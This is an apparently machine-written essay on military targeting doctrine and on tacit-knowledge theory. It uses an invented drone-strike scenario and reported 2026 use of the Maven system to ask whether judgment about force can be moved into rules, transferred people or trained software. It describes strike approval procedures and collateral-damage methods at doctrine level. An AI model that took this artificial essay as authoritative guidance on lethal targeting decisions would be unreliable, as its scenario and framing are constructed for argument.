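# Collective tacit knowledge and military targeting: can judgment about force be separated from the units that practise it?

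## Targeting decisions and what it would mean to detach the judgment in them

Targeting is the process by which armed forces select, check, approve and attack targets, and then assess the result. Much of this process is written down in treaties, manuals, lists and orders, but the people who do the work also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as what an ordinary evening looks like in a particular valley, or how sure a colleague has to be before she speaks up. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether such knowledge belongs to a trained person or to a working group, and a machine might now be able to learn it from records. The answer matters in practice to an armed force that wants to hand decisions about force to new people, rules or software.

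In an invented case, a drone crew is watching a walled compound at dusk. Four men come out of the gate carrying long, wrapped bundles and load them onto a pickup truck. Two days earlier, an informant reported a rocket team somewhere in the district. The crew has written rules on when it may fire, a list of protected buildings, including a clinic 300 metres away, and a procedure for estimating how far a given missile's blast reaches. It cannot tell from these whether the bundles hold rockets or irrigation pipe. An analyst who has watched the valley for months notices that the men are not hurrying and that a boy has climbed onto the truck. She remembers that farmers there move pipe in the evening at this time of year, and she asks the crew to wait. The pilot has worked with her long enough to know that she seldom asks for this. If she is wrong about the pipe, someone still has to decide whether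 to fire beside the compound, follow the truck to an empty road or let it go.

### The steps of a strike

The standard US account of targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for operations that involve more than one service. NATO's process is nearly the same. Ekelhof (2018) reconstructed it in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* from doctrine, courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Both processes have six phases, which staffs often run at the same time or revisit.

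The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, begins the targeting process by setting objectives and priorities and deciding who may approve targets. In NATO, the council of member governments has already approved broad sets of targets, such as air defences, so some selection happens before anyone has looked at a particular building.

Intelligence analysts and targeteers (staff with special training in analysing targets) then develop the targets. They study a whole system, such as an enemy's fuel supply, work down to single sites or people, and keep an electronic folder on each one. Ekelhof reports that studying one system can take many months, and puts intelligence staff's share of targeting work at roughly 85 to 90 percent. Much of this work is inference. Cameras and other sensors pick up a target's physical features, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force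 Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that analysts mostly cannot observe its function directly and may have to speculate and reason their way to an answer. In the example, the crew can see a truck but has to infer that it belongs to a rocket team.

Targets are checked through vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review the evidence about what the target is. In validation, a board or similar body asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Ekelhof's list of validation questions includes whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would follow from not attacking it. She treats vetting as necessary for every target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it an option for targets that the commander thinks staff may have mischaracterised or that may have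 both civilian and military uses, because the agencies lack the capacity to vet everything. The commander keeps the authority to attack even if the agencies express doubt. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places.

Weaponeers, who match weapons to targets, next work out what it would take to produce the effect the commander wants, and trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. The commander's military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and gives advice throughout the cycle, but the commander makes the decision. In NATO, the proposals go to a coordination board, where legal, political and other advisers sit with representatives of the member nations and of the land, sea, air and special operations forces. The commander hears them and approves, rejects or suspends each target.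 In the US system, if the expected civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The unit that receives the task plans the attack in detail, confirms that the target is still valid and carries the attack out. It has to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Afterwards analysts assess the effects, and their findings shape the next round of objectives. Ekelhof warns that harm to civilians may not be apparent after an air attack and that confirming it can require people on the ground. If nobody is there to check, the unit may never learn that it judged badly.

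The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target in time to plan for it. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. Staff may have only minutes to find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage, and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold them to the same general standards but accept that they will know less about the target. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, most of the steps can happen on board, and approval takes much less time. The truck is a dynamic case. People in that position have little time to consult, so they depend on already knowing what the commander wants, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff count on that knowledge to speed up the decision. Self-defence is faster still, and Ekelhof leaves it out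 of her analysis because no elaborate targeting process precedes it.

### The legal and military terms

Discrimination means telling lawful military targets from civilians and civilian objects, a duty lawyers call distinction. Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish between the two at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the duty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the treaty's definition of military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use effectively helps military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Under the last condition, an object's status can change with the circumstances. A school is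 a civilian object, but it can become a military objective when troops take up position in it, and it may stop being one when they leave.

The same manual defines positive identification as "an identification derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics", by eye or by electronic means. US ground forces entered Iraq in 2003 with a card that set a more demanding standard, reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. A crew could identify the pickup truck down to its model, and so meet the manual's definition, without being reasonably certain that it was a legitimate military target. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war), argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality and credibility of its sources. In the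 example, much depends on who the informant was and what a rocket team can do in two days.

Rules of engagement are a military authority's directives on when, and within what limits, its forces may begin or continue to fight. They reflect policy as well as law, so they can rule out a strike that the law would allow. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), written by US Army lawyers for their colleagues, says that lawyers and operators "must speak the same language" if the rules are to be useful to forces in the field. One term they must share is hostile intent, which the US standing rules of engagement define as the threat of imminent use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people or property. This definition leaves a great deal to soldiers' judgment, because imminent need not mean immediate and they must assess imminence from all the facts and circumstances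 they know at the time.

The rule of proportionality bars an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To inform this decision, trained staff carry out collateral damage estimation, a standard method for showing the commander how much incidental harm a particular weapon risks. Much of this procedure is written down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on the subject, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), has procedures for identifying protected sites, verifying and distributing the no-strike list, changing a site's status and reducing the expected harm, along with a section on the method's limitations. The method estimates harm but does not determine whether that harm is excessive. Lawyers usually approach that question by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and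 the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out settling it "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

For some years US commanders also used a number, known as the NCV, to set the level of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The military removed it from doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended such numbers in comments that Defense Daily reported. She argued that a number is a "forcing mechanism" that makes people discuss, before they enter a theatre of war, how many civilian casualties are acceptable. If she is right, even a number was useful mainly because of the discussion it started among the staff.

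Restraint is holding back force that one is able, and sometimes permitted, to use. Joint doctrine counts it among the general principles of operations, with the purpose of preventing unnecessary force. Planners also use the word for a higher command's order not to do a particular thing, and such an order is already in writing. The analyst's request to wait is restraint in the ordinary sense, since it asked the crew to hold fire when they might have been entitled to shoot.

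### Tacit knowledge and three kinds of detachment

The analyst's knowledge of pipe and evenings is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, or cannot state, in words or rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, brought the term into use in the 1950s and 1960s. Most people can recognise a face, for example, but hardly anyone can explain how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later argued that experts respond to a situation directly instead of applying rules to it. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that one kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, so individuals can draw on it only by taking part in the group's life. Military doctrine leaves room for all these kinds of knowledge. NATO's targeting manual, as Ekelhof points out, includes the warning that it "requires judgment in application".

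To detach judgment is to move it out of the unit that practises it. A unit here is any working group whose members see and correct one another's conduct, such as a platoon, a drone crew or a targeting cell. Applying the literature to targeting gives three views on whether this is possible. On the group view, which follows Collins, part of the judgment cannot leave the unit. On the personal view, which follows Polanyi and Dreyfus, the judgment belongs to whoever has had the training and experience. On the records view, a machine can learn it from a large enough record of what units did. But "moving judgment out" can mean quite different things, and the answers these views give differ depending on which is meant.

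An armed force might ask the analyst to write her judgment down as rules. Her card for new crews might say that in planting season, at dusk, with children about, long bundles are probably pipe. The card would help newcomers, but it would go out of date when the season changed, and an enemy who guessed the rule could exploit it by putting a boy on every truck. Someone would then have to decide when the card no longer applied, and a second card with rules for that decision would have the same problem. None of the three views implies that such cards are enough, but they differ on what the cards leave out. On the group view, the cards leave out the crew's shared and changing sense of what counts as a normal case. On the personal view, they leave out the analyst's trained perception. On the records view, they leave out only a pattern too detailed to put into sentences, which software could store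 in another form.

The analyst could also leave. She might transfer to a crew on another continent or go to work for a contractor, taking ten years of practice with her. On the personal view, the judgment goes with her, although she will have new terrain to learn. On the group view, she takes much of it but loses access to the rest, because the old crew's standard for when to wait will keep changing without her, and nobody in the new crew yet knows what it means when she asks. On the records view, her departure matters little if someone kept the video and the logs. Armed forces routinely rotate people through units, so of the three versions of the question, ordinary military experience probably bears most directly on this one.

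The last possibility is to reproduce the judgment in a machine trained on records: the video, the crew's messages, the target folders, the approvals and, if kept, the decisions not to fire. On the records view, this could be sufficient, given enough cases and a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The personal view gives reasons to doubt this, since Dreyfus thought that human skill depends on having a body and caring how things turn out. On the group view, the machine would learn the unit's past decisions without becoming a member of the unit. Colleagues could not correct it after a shift as they would a person who had been too quick, and its version of the unit's standard would start to go out of date once the records stopped.

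Evidence about one kind of detachment is weak evidence about another. The failure of written rules would not show that a machine trained on records will fail, because such a machine need not work from written rules. If a veteran analyst does well in a new crew, that is some evidence that a person can carry the judgment from one crew to another, but weak evidence about software, because she went on learning from the new crew's members. A working system may also combine all three kinds, with a model trained on old decisions, written limits on what it may recommend, and former analysts who check the output.

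### The scale of Maven in 2026

The question has become practical because the US military now runs a large part of its targeting through one piece of software, the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for analysts and commanders, and processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At a conference, a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

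Defense officials told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and that it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages roughly one target every three minutes in the first 96 hours, and about 340 a day over the 38 days.

These counts do not measure how much judgment the software took over. Staff may have developed many of the targets months or years earlier, as deliberate targeting allows, and a strike that Maven helped with may have had a full board review or very little review. At that pace, a target can get an analyst's close attention only if a great many analysts work in parallel or someone did the work long before.

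Maven also accumulates records, and more of what units report now passes through it because the Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that operators rebuild the process developers give them to make it work better. So the records a machine might learn from are growing while the units that produce them are changing how they work with the software.

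## Collins: some knowledge belongs to the group and cannot be moved out of it

Records can stand in for a unit's judgment only if a person or a machine can recover that judgment from them. Harry Collins, who has long studied how physicists learn from one another, gives the most developed reason for doubting that this is always possible. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. The obstacle may be just the way people happen to deal with one another, the human body, or the nature of society. He can foresee no way around the last of these. His main examples are lasers, bicycles and traffic, and he does not himself extend the argument to targeting.

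### Strings and their interpretation

Collins starts with explicit knowledge because he thinks earlier writers treated it as easy and so made tacit knowledge look mysterious. He points out that for nearly the whole history of the universe, things happened without anyone telling anyone anything. His basic unit is the "string", any piece of matter with a pattern on it, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or the 0s and 1s in a computer. Strings mean nothing by themselves, but people can interpret them. Strings can also have a purely physical effect, as when people once treated a swelling on a tendon by hitting it with the family Bible. They can leave a copy of their pattern on something, or set off a mechanical response, as new code does in a computer.

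Parade-ground drill shows the difference between a mechanical response and an interpretation. A new recruit who hears the sergeant major shout "'Shun!" works out that he should come to attention. If the sergeant major announces that today the word means "relax", the recruit can probably manage that too. A thoroughly drilled soldier would find the switch very hard, because he reacts before he has thought about the word. Armies want this automatic reaction because working out an order on the battlefield gives a soldier time to become afraid.

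Explicit knowledge, on this account, is knowledge that strings can carry to someone who can use them. People call knowledge "explicable" in four senses: a longer explanation can work where a short one failed; someone can change the string into a more usable form, as a translator does; an engineer can build a machine that does what people do; or a scientist can explain the causes at work. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another, since a physicist can explain a skill that no reader could learn from the explanation. Whether an armed force can write down what it knows for a new crew is therefore a separate question from whether it can build a machine that does the same thing, although either would make the knowledge explicable in one sense.

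Interpretation also raises an old problem that Collins takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, which is that rules do not contain the rules for their own application. To follow the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street", for example, people have to know what counts as too close, how that varies with the circumstances, and how to recognise which circumstances they are in. Any rules for those things would need further rules. The analyst's card about irrigation pipe had this problem. People plainly do follow rules, so they must also be relying on something else, which Collins explains with his three kinds of tacit knowledge.

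### Relational knowledge: what people could say but have not said

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has explained, although both parties have enough in common for an explanation to work. Collins finds five ways this happens, the simplest of which is concealment. One laser scientist said that he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and masters in Japanese potteries expect apprentices to steal their secrets by watching. In targeting, the same thing happens when an intelligence agency withholds information from a drone crew to protect an informant.

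Other knowledge is ostensive, meaning that people can point at the thing but it is too complicated to describe. Some knowledge would cost too much to write out. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who could not list the contents of his store but can walk straight to any part a customer describes. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but if he is reliable, it may be cheaper to keep him.

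The last two ways are harder to notice. In what Collins calls mismatched saliences, an expert sincerely tries to explain everything but wrongly assumes that the learner already knows some essential detail. She cannot solve this by telling him everything she knows, because the list would never end. With unrecognised knowledge, the way she does something matters, but neither she nor anyone else knows that it does. Others can learn it from her only by working beside her and copying her habits.

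Each of these obstacles can be removed individually. People can give up a secret, pay for a catalogue or run the experiment that reveals which detail was important. They cannot remove all the obstacles at once, because that would take a world without secrets, a finished science and complete knowledge of what everyone else knows. Collins makes an exception for very small groups, such as military platoons, whose members live or work together for much of their lives and may come close to knowing what the others know. So when a crew gets by on nods and half-sentences, its members may simply share a lot of knowledge that they have never needed to say aloud. A commander who assumed that this knowledge could never be stated would give up on debriefing them too early.

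### Somatic knowledge: balancing a bicycle

Michael Polanyi made cycling his standard example of tacit knowledge because cyclists cannot say how they stay upright. Yet he also wrote down the rule for doing it. When a bicycle moving at speed v tilts by an angle α, the rider has to steer towards the tilt along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the radius needed, and doubling the tilt halves it. Learners cannot use the rule because they would fall before they could work out the curve.

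Collins argues that only the speed of human brains and reactions prevents riders from using the rule, and he calls this kind of knowledge somatic-limit tacit knowledge. Engineers could build the rule into a machine with fast enough feedback. People could even use it themselves on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would fall slowly enough for the rider to look up each correction in a booklet. He puts winning at chess in the same group. Grandmasters rely on patterns that they cannot fully explain, whereas IBM's Deep Blue beat them by calculating a few moves further ahead. He thinks the grandmasters would calculate too if they had a hundred years for each move.

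The body's materials sometimes make a task easier. A sieve sorts irregular stones through an understandable interplay of shape, friction and shaking, but computing that interplay would be extremely laborious. The brain may likewise depend on its materials to recognise that one chess position resembles another, in which case engineers might never manage to copy this ability in silicon. Collins calls this somatic-affordance tacit knowledge. He regards the obstacle as practical, since scientists could in principle explain what the brain is doing.

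Neither sort of somatic knowledge gives a reason to think that judgment is tied to a unit. If an analyst's ability to spot a hurried walk is somatic, it is tied to her, and she can take it anywhere. Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus put far more weight on the trained person than Collins does. One of Collins's stated aims is to "demote the body and promote society" in the study of knowledge.

### Collective knowledge: riding in traffic

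A machine that could balance a bicycle perfectly still could not cycle to work, because riders also have to deal with drivers. At a busy junction, for instance, a rider has to make eye contact in a way that secures safe passage without inviting an unwanted response. What works in Amsterdam may not work in Delhi or Beijing. Collins found similar differences in driving. He reports that Italian drivers expect surprises from one another and cope with them, while British and American drivers, who are supposed to follow the rules, react to violations with rage. On his first visit to China, his driver left an elevated highway by crossing to the wrong side and going down the on-ramp. The cars coming up parted to let them through, and the Chinese passengers found nothing odd in it.

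Collins warns against treating descriptions such as "drivers share responsibility" as instructions. The phrase fits both Italy and China, but Chinese habits would not work in Italy, and a newcomer to either country would not learn from it how far to trust the next car. People learn that by driving there. Collins calls what they learn collective tacit knowledge. He locates it in society and describes the individual as a parasite on it. Someone who has learned to balance on a bicycle never forgets how, but a native speaker who loses contact with other speakers falls behind as the language changes.

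Nobody can explain how people keep up with such changes. Collins calls this the socialisation problem, and he argues that engineers would have to solve it before they could build a machine with collective knowledge. Exposure to human society is evidently not enough, because a pet cat or dog gets as much of it as a baby does but never learns to talk or picks up the family's ideas of clean and dirty. He concludes that only humans can absorb social rules, a position he calls Social Cartesianism.

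In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had already worked out what this means for machines. A salute is a mimeomorphic action, which means soldiers can perform it by making the same movement every time. A machine could copy that movement from a recording. A greeting is polimorphic, because the right way to do it depends on the social context. Someone who repeated yesterday's cheerful greeting at a funeral would copy the behaviour but get the action wrong. Many tasks involve both kinds of action. The movement of a salute may be fixed, but a soldier still has to judge when to salute.

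Collins describes a machine that records a skilled worker's arm movements as he sprays a chair with paint, and then plays them back. The machine sprays that kind of chair very well, which can hide what the recording leaves out. It doesn't capture the worker's knowledge that paint costs money, which surfaces people would look at, or when a rougher job would do, and he would have sprayed differently if the paint had been running out. The analyst's request to wait also depends on knowledge that a recording would leave out. The pilot takes the request seriously because the analyst seldom makes it, and the same words from a colleague who asked every evening would call for a different response.

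Collins argues that no foreseeable method would give machines collective tacit knowledge, but he does not claim to have proved that they will never have it. This is one of several strengths of "cannot" that he distinguishes, ranging from logical impossibility down to "I cannot tell you because it's a secret". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he says that "some genius" might explain the social tomorrow, but he does not expect anyone to get there by small steps from existing methods. His position is therefore partly a forecast about technology, and later technology can count against it.

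### What the laboratory studies show

In the early 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser, a new design that American laboratories had already built. Written accounts were available, but he found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) recounts that every scientist who copied the laser had got some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact and discussion.

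One of the builders, Bob Harrison, knew that the leads connecting the top capacitors to the electrodes had to be short. He made them what he considered short, and the laser did not work. To get them as short as people with working lasers meant, he had to mount the large, heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. Physicists later understood that the lead's inductance was what mattered, and the requirement became eight inches or less, which anyone could check with a ruler. Until then, the meaning of "short" had been a convention among people who had working lasers.

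Collins found a similar pattern in a later study of sapphire, published in 2001. A group in Glasgow wanted to measure the crystal's Q, or quality factor, which is higher the more slowly its vibrations die away. They had been hanging the sapphire from steel piano wire. An experienced Russian experimenter gave them very fine Chinese silk thread, because his team had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower values. Tungsten wire could perhaps double the result, but only if the experimenter polished it to a degree that nobody could describe and clamped it with great care. The Glasgow group realised how much the thread and the clamps mattered only after working with him.

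Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections, and concluded that designing a bomb takes judgment that designers pass on in person. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Even if the documents survived, a later team would have to partly reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

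These studies are good evidence that written instructions often fail where personal contact succeeds, but much weaker evidence for collective knowledge. Collins notes that close contact "proves nothing about the nature of the knowledge", because it also helps people pass on things they could have written down. He has since conceded that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, as the eight-inch rule suggests, and that his earlier writings did not distinguish the three kinds. Pinch (2013), a sociologist who has written books with Collins, questioned some of the conclusions Collins draws from his examples. The weapons case is also ambiguous. A retiring generation of designers would take with them secrets, trained eyes and a shared sense of what counts as a sound design, and the loss alone would not show which was essential.

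So the case for collective knowledge depends mainly on language, traffic and the regress of rules, and only slightly on the laboratory studies. If an armed force finds that new crews learn to judge strikes only by sitting beside experienced ones, it has found tacit knowledge of some kind, but it would need to investigate further before concluding that the knowledge belongs to the group.

### Disputes over the classification

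The journal *Philosophia Scientiae* published a symposium on Collins's book in 2013, and several contributors doubted that he had classified the right things. Thornton argues that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. Collins had written that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", since a robot might use Polanyi's formula. But a robot's ability to use the formula doesn't change what a cyclist who has never heard of it knows. Thornton also asks who had the tacit knowledge in the laser case. Some scientists copied a design that happened to have short leads without knowing that the length mattered, which looks more like luck than knowledge.

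Collins had answered a version of this in his reply to reviewers, saying that to know something is to be able to do it. By that standard, the scientists who could build working lasers knew how to build them. This seems a reasonable use of "know", but it does not address Thornton's complaint about the robot. Both views are useful for targeting if they are kept separate. An armed force needs to know whether a task requires a human when it buys software, and what an analyst has learned and how when it posts her to another continent.

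The relational category has attracted most of the criticism. Taber (2013), a specialist in science education, calls it an interloper in his review *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. If one person knows something and has not told another, he argues, the knowledge is explicit for the first and missing for the second, so neither has it tacitly. Collins admits that the category is a "ragbag", but defends it on the grounds that people have to acquire such knowledge in the same way as the other kinds, by spending time with those who have it. Taber also doubts that collective knowledge is impossible to state. He suggests that if people can detect the social cues that guide their actions, someone could in principle list the cues and program them into a machine. Collins can reply that each item on the list would need interpreting and that the list would keep changing. This reply is strong against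 a system whose rules a programmer writes by hand, but weaker against one that learns the cues from examples and can be retrained when they change.

Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, instead recommends studying how people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge, because they have used it in labour disputes and to protect the autonomy of professions. Soldiers or analysts who say that only insiders can judge their decisions may be right, but the claim also protects them from outside review, so investigators have reason to ask which part of the judgment nobody could put into words.

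### Lowney on animals and learning machines

Collins separates bodily skill, animals and neural networks from human social life. Charles Lowney, a philosopher who builds on Polanyi's work, thinks this is a mistake. A neural network is a program with many weighted connections, which training adjusts until the output is right. Collins regarded such training as simple conditioning, like teaching a dog to fetch. He added that networks run on ordinary digital computers, so anyone could read off the 0s and 1s and copy them to another machine, which is impossible with a person.

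Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, replies that conditioning makes a response more likely but does not fix it. A dog trained to sit still faces a difficult decision when a rabbit runs by. Reading off a network's digits does not explain it either, because its middle layers combine the inputs in ways too tangled for its programmers to take apart. Lowney compares this to a karate student who, after months of following instructions, one day finds he can put the power of his hips into a punch. Following Polanyi, he holds that knowledge that cannot be fully stated appears at many levels of life, from simple organisms upwards, and that social knowledge is only one of these levels.

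Whether or not one accepts the larger picture, Lowney has exposed a weak point in Collins's argument. Collins treats building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit. But the builders of a learning system can have a machine that works and still be unable to tell a trainee what it has learned. So the fact that nobody can state how to do something is no reason to believe that no machine can do it. The regress of rules shows at most that a list of rules will not be enough. To exclude machines, Collins has to rely on his separate claim that only humans can keep up with a changing society.

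Traffic was his main illustration of that claim, but driverless cars now make their way through traffic to their destinations. Lowney mentions this but says that Collins was "not really" wrong, because collective knowledge is still an important and distinct achievement. He also agrees that computers cannot yet do what people do with it. The cars seem more damaging to Collins's claim than Lowney allows. Collins could reply that engineers keep the cars up to date and that other drivers make allowances for them. He does argue that people correct machines' mistakes so automatically that they credit the machines with abilities they lack, and he calls such machines "social prostheses". But if engineers can keep a machine up to date well enough for it to drive, they have avoided the socialisation problem in that case without solving it. Whether the same is possible for judgments about force depends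 on what records and corrections are available. Language models, which Collins has also written about, are a more direct test of this than cars.

In an earlier exchange, Collins gave a better answer to Lowney's example of creativity in the body, a martial artist who meets an unfamiliar strike with a new and fitting move. Collins replied that all three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. He wrote that hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would also win the fight, but it would not be a right move, and the criteria for right moves are collective. Restraint in war raises the same issue. Whether a missile will destroy the truck is a technical question, and a crew that knows the answer still has to judge whether firing is right.

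### Turner: individual habits and feedback

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science at the University of South Florida, makes the most serious objection. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". The members of a drone crew learn from one another, which is a social fact. A collective fact would be that the crew has a single standard over and above what each member has learned. Turner thinks writers on tacit knowledge routinely give evidence of social facts and then draw conclusions about collective ones.

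Turner sets out the argument for a shared tacit framework in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013): people communicate, they could not do so without sharing a framework, and therefore they share one. He accepts that explicit rules are never enough and that people also need something tacit, but he denies that it has to be the same thing in each of them. For two people to share a tacit framework, the same complicated content would have to get into both heads, although neither can state it. Ordinary teaching is full of errors even when the teacher can say what she means, so a method that accurately copied unstated content would be, in his words, "little short of magical".

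Turner's alternative is habit. People try things, other people and the world respond, and each person develops habits that work. Training makes their performances look alike without making the underlying habits the same. Experience on the job produces still more variety, because nobody has designed the feedback to make people uniform. Suppose two analysts both ask their crews to wait when they see a child near a truck. One thinks fighters rarely bring children along. The other once watched a strike kill a boy and now hesitates whenever she sees a child. Their colleagues would say they share a standard, and would be right about every case so far. But the two analysts will respond differently when they see a child beside a truck that is certainly carrying rockets and that the crew could lawfully fire on.

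Turner (2012) argues in *Making the Tacit Explicit* that when people explain their tacit knowledge, they construct a statement for a particular audience, using their sense of what that audience will understand. They are not retrieving something like sentences already in their heads. On this view, the analyst would have composed her card for newcomers, and she would write a different one for a lawyer. If so, there was never a complete set of rules in her head, or in the crew, to extract.

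Collins had defended the idea of the social before Turner's paper appeared. In his reply to reviewers, he compares it to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch and which seemed to act at a distance, but had evident consequences. He uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain the social itself. The comparison is not very convincing, because astronomers could use Newton's law to work out how strong the pull would be and where to look for a planet, and Collins has nothing like it. Turner also claims that habits and feedback already explain everything that collective knowledge was supposed to explain.

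The sociologist Barry Barnes has a better reply to Turner. He argues that a shared practice is more than the sum of individual habits, because the people involved have to bring it about together. The members of a crew keep their habits similar by noticing what the others do, objecting to some of it and adjusting, and those who correct others are subject to correction too. Turner can accept this, because on his account feedback keeps performances similar, but then he also needs the group as the source of that feedback.

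### What is left of the group view if Turner is right

Turner's account of where the knowledge is seems stronger than Collins's. Nobody has explained how a group could store a standard anywhere except in its members' habits, its documents and its equipment, and Collins's laboratory cases do not require anything more. The claim that some knowledge "belongs to the group" would then be false if it means the group holds something its members do not.

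A weaker version of the group view still holds. People can move judgment out of a unit, but it then becomes less reliable, at a rate that depends on how quickly the unit's circumstances and habits change. A transferred analyst, a written card and a trained machine would all drift from the old crew's standard because the people whose corrections keep the crew's habits in step stay behind. The ability to recognise a type of launcher might stay reliable for years, while knowledge of what an unhurried evening looks like in one valley might be out of date within a year.

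This is much weaker than Collins's claim, especially about machines. If correction is all that keeps people's habits aligned, Turner's account allows that a machine the crew corrected every day might stay aligned too. Collins would reply that correction works on people because they can already absorb social rules, and that a machine would learn only the particular corrections. A test could give the crew, a transferred analyst and a regularly corrected machine cases unlike any they had seen. Collins would expect the machine to go wrong where the right answer depended on a recent change in how the crew worked that nobody had thought to mention. If Turner is right, the people would not agree perfectly either, and the analyst would differ more from her old crew the longer she had been away.

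## Polanyi and Dreyfus: judgment belongs to the trained person

An analyst who has been away from her old crew for a year may no longer share its habits, but she can probably still tell a farmer from a rocket team. On the personal view, that ability is the judgment an armed force should care about. A group trained her in it, and she kept it when she left. Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus both give reasons for this view, though Polanyi gives the group a much larger role.

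### Polanyi: attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi starts from the fact that people rely on many things they do not focus on. A woman who recognises a friend relies on the shape of his eyes and mouth, but she attends to his face. Polanyi called her awareness of the eyes and mouth subsidiary and her awareness of the face focal, and he thought that all knowing moves from subsidiary to focal awareness. Lowney illustrates this with a portrait of the American journalist Ida B. Wells made from pictures of women and pamphlets from the campaigns for women's suffrage and civil rights. Viewers see Wells when they stand back, but when they examine a single photograph they see somebody else and can no longer see her.

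This explains why skilled people cannot say everything they know. When the analyst focuses on a clue, it stops working as a clue and she relies on others to make sense of it, so every list she makes will leave something out. She can still name many of the clues, because anyone who has seen the whole can go back and pick out its parts. Once she has seen that the men in the compound are finishing a day's work, she can mention the boy and the slow pace. A newcomer who stopped the video and studied the boy, and then the bundles, would find nothing in either that rules out rockets. An officer who reviews her decision should therefore expect her stated reasons to be incomplete even when she is honest.

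In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi calls this kind of trained perception connoisseurship. Wine tasters, cotton graders and doctors have it. He describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student can make out only the heart and ribs, with a few blotches between them, and the experts seem to be inventing what they describe. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to forget about the ribs and see the lungs. People learning to read drone video are presumably in much the same position. But Polanyi assumed that connoisseurship survives in science and industry only where nobody has found a measurement to replace it.

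Because connoisseurs cannot state all their clues, they have to teach by example. The apprentice copies the master before he can see why she is right, and he picks up rules that she does not know she follows. Polanyi concluded that a craft dies if one generation fails to practise it, and that a society that wants to keep such knowledge must accept the authority of a tradition. This is close to Collins's view that some knowledge belongs to the group and cannot be moved out of it. But for Polanyi each apprentice has to put the clues together for himself, and once the student can see the lungs, he can see them in a hospital where nobody knows him. Turner's doubt that unstated content can be copied from one person to another also applies to apprentices, but it does little to weaken this part of Polanyi's view, since master and apprentice could reach the same diagnosis from different clues.

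### Five stages from novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought that people become skilled by ceasing to rely on rules. Their model grew out of a dispute in the US Air Force, which Hubert described to interviewers in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996). The Air Force prepared pilots for emergencies by making them memorise rules and testing them every few months. Jack Thorpe, a young officer with a doctorate in psychology, wanted to put pilots in simulated emergencies instead and show them whether their responses worked. He had read Hubert's attack on rule-based AI and offered research money. Hubert said he knew nothing about pilots or skills, but Stuart persuaded him to accept.

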